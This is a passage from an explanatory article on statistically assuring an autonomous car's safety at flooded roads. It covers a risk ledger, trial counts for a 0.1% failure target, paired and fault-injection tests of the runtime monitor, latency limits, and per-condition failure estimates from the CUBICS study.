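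The designers can also cause a shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that new safety margins change how robots move, which can change the prediction errors the margins were meant to cover. If a team calibrates its flood alarm at 40 mph and then makes the car slow to 20 mph, the camera's images of the water change. The team has to recalibrate or add an allowance for the difference.

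### Adding up the risks

Each of these guarantees covers part of the system. Wan and colleagues combine the parts in a risk ledger, which limits the probability of harm during a run to

Γ + Σεₜ + η.

As in the bound for the common safe set, Γ is the risk that the monitor wrongly rules out the true condition, and η is the risk that the safety proof fails. The new term, εₜ, is the risk that the check at step t approves an action outside the common safe set. The sum is valid whether or not these failures are independent.

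Here is an invented ledger for one approach to a flood, with a total limit of 0.001.

| Risk | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation (Γ) | debris looks like a visible kerb, so the monitor rules out deep water | 0.0004 |
| Admission (Σεₜ) | the check wrongly approves "continue" | 0 |
| Design (η) | the brakes are weaker than the proof assumed | 0.0003 |
| Total | | 0.0007 |

The admission risk is zero because the check is a fixed calculation. Suppose the team replaces it with a random simulation that is wrong once in 100,000 decisions. At ten decisions per second, an eight-second approach has 80 decisions, which add 0.0008 to the risk. The total risk is then 0.0015, which is above the limit.

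Estimation risk accumulates in the same way. If the set leaves out the true condition with probability 0.0001 at each of the 80 decisions, the risk for the whole approach could be as high as 0.008. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend statistical methods that limit the risk over the whole run at once.

Retries can raise the admission risk well above the error rate for a single proposal, even if the planner isn't trying to deceive the monitor. In the earlier example of a planner that retries, an error rate of 5% per proposal became 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, over ten independent proposals. The total could be as high as 50% if the errors never coincide, and it stays at 5% if they all have the same cause. Working out the allowed actions before seeing any proposal removes this effect. Skipping the check when the planner reports high confidence would bring the problem back and make it worse,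 because the planner could then get any proposal approved by reporting high confidence.

If the ledger's limits hold for every possible planner, a company can retrain or replace its planner without redoing the safety argument, as long as the estimator, the check and the fallback stay the same. This doesn't work with an alarm calibrated on one controller's runs, because a new controller may reach situations the old one avoided.

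The ledger can't supply its own numbers. Somebody has to justify the 0.0004 for debris, and that takes tests.

### A test plan for the flooded road

Suppose the car slows to 20 mph when it detects water, looks for the kerb at 20 metres, continues if the kerb is visible and otherwise stops. The aim is to show with 95% confidence that the car enters deep water in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with deep water. Each trial should run the whole system, as in Hu's verification of a filter together with its inference.

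To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001, the team needs about 3,000 deep-water trials with no failures. If the rate were 0.001, the probability of n trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 0.05 at 2,995 trials. If the team wants to allow one failure, it needs about 4,740 trials and has to choose this limit before starting. If it changes the software after a failure, the count starts again.

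All 3,000 trials must be in deep water. In a natural mix, only about 300 of 3,000 floods would be deep, and 300 trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate in deep water is below 1%. The average failure rate over all floods can also make a dangerous policy look safe. A car that drives into one deep flood in 200 fails in one flood in 2,000 overall. That meets the 0.1% limit, even though the car's failure rate in deep water is five times too high.

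The team should test shallow water separately, because a car that always stops would pass every deep-water trial. Fifty-nine shallow-water trials without a needless stop are enough to show that the car stops needlessly in fewer than 5% of shallow floods.

Running 3,000 trials with real cars and real floods is impractical, so most trials will use simulation or recorded images, with a smaller number on a test track to check the brakes and the timing. The trials also have to differ from one another, because 3,000 runs at the same simulated puddle provide hardly more evidence than one.

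**Paired tests.** The testers run the same approach twice and change only the hidden condition.

| What changes | Other circumstances | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of 10 cm or 60 cm | clear view of the kerb if the water is shallow | continues through 10 cm, stops before 60 cm |
| Depth of 10 cm or 60 cm | leaves hide the kerb | stops both times |
| Close follower or clear road behind | no view to the rear | brakes gently enough for a follower both times |

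The pairs show whether the car responds to the hidden condition or to something that usually accompanies it, such as heavy rain. They can also expose a flaw in the simulator. If leaves hide the kerb but the car still tells the two depths apart, the simulator may be drawing deep water in a darker colour, in which case the car's success won't carry over to a real road. If the readings are the same and the depths need different responses, the bound on false permissions and false refusals means no change to the software alone will fix the problem.

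**Latency.** The car first detects the kerb at 20 metres and has to decide by 14, which gives it about 0.67 seconds at 20 mph. If the monitor usually takes 0.2 seconds but sometimes takes a full second, its average is within that limit, but on the slow occasions the car enters the water at about 12 mph. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) reports a Simplex design that took 0.0281 milliseconds on average to calculate its safe region and 4.13 in the worst case, which was nearly 150 times longer but still fitted within its 50-millisecond control cycle. The flood team should measure the longest delay from camera to brakes while the computer is under its heaviest load.

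*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists several ways a monitor itself can fail, including out-of-date information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and too many alerts. Testers can cause these failures on purpose.

| Fault to introduce | Passing result |
|---|---|
| The camera repeats an old image of a visible kerb | the monitor rejects the image by its time stamp, and the car stops |
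| The monitor crashes | the brakes receive no permission to continue, and the car stops |
| The connection to remote staff fails | the car still makes its own decision before the deadline |
| Other alarms flood the system | the deep-water alarm still reaches the brakes in time |

A monitor that sends a signal only when something is wrong would fail the crash test, because a crashed monitor would look the same as one that has found no problem. The survey also recommends watching for gradual changes after deployment. If the safety filter intervenes more often each month, the margins may be shrinking even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

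### When nobody is sure which situation the data came from

After the tests, the team can use data from the road to check whether the failure rate still holds, but it has to sort the data by situation. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) showed why by estimating what share of the people in driving scenes a vision model detected in each combination of weather and light.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found |
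|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall figure hides the poor result in fog. That result comes from only 22 people, so the method also reports much higher uncertainty for it. The estimate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, so 5 out of 22 becomes 25%. This keeps estimates based on little data away from 0% and 100%.

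When the situation is uncertain, CUBICS divides each result among the possible situations. If the system is 80% sure that it is in fog and 20% sure that the air is clear, one missed person counts as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 of a failure in clear air. The experiments didn't test this division, because the situation was always known or came from a label.

Wrong labels matter most where data are scarce. Suppose 22 detections from clear days, about 0.5% of the total, are mislabelled "fog, dawn or dusk". At the clear-day rate, they would raise the estimate for fog from 25% to 44%. Herd and colleagues found the same pattern when they deliberately moved results between situations. They conclude that mislabelling mainly makes the situations harder to tell apart, but in a safety case this error is dangerous because it makes performance in fog look better than it is.

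Dividing the results among conditions can greatly understate the failure rate in a dangerous condition when the estimate of the situation comes from the system under test. Suppose a car meets 1,000 floods, 100 of them deep, and continues after one "shallow" reading from the noisy sensor. The sensor misreads ten of the deep floods as shallow, so the car drives into 10% of all deep water. Each time, the car assigns deep water a probability of only 0.014. Splitting the ten failures according to that probability attributes about 0.14 of a failure to deep water and 9.86 to shallow water, so the estimated failure rate in deep water is 0.14% instead of 10%.

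The team should therefore determine the true depth afterwards, from a water gauge, a survey of the road or the state of the car, and record each result under that depth.
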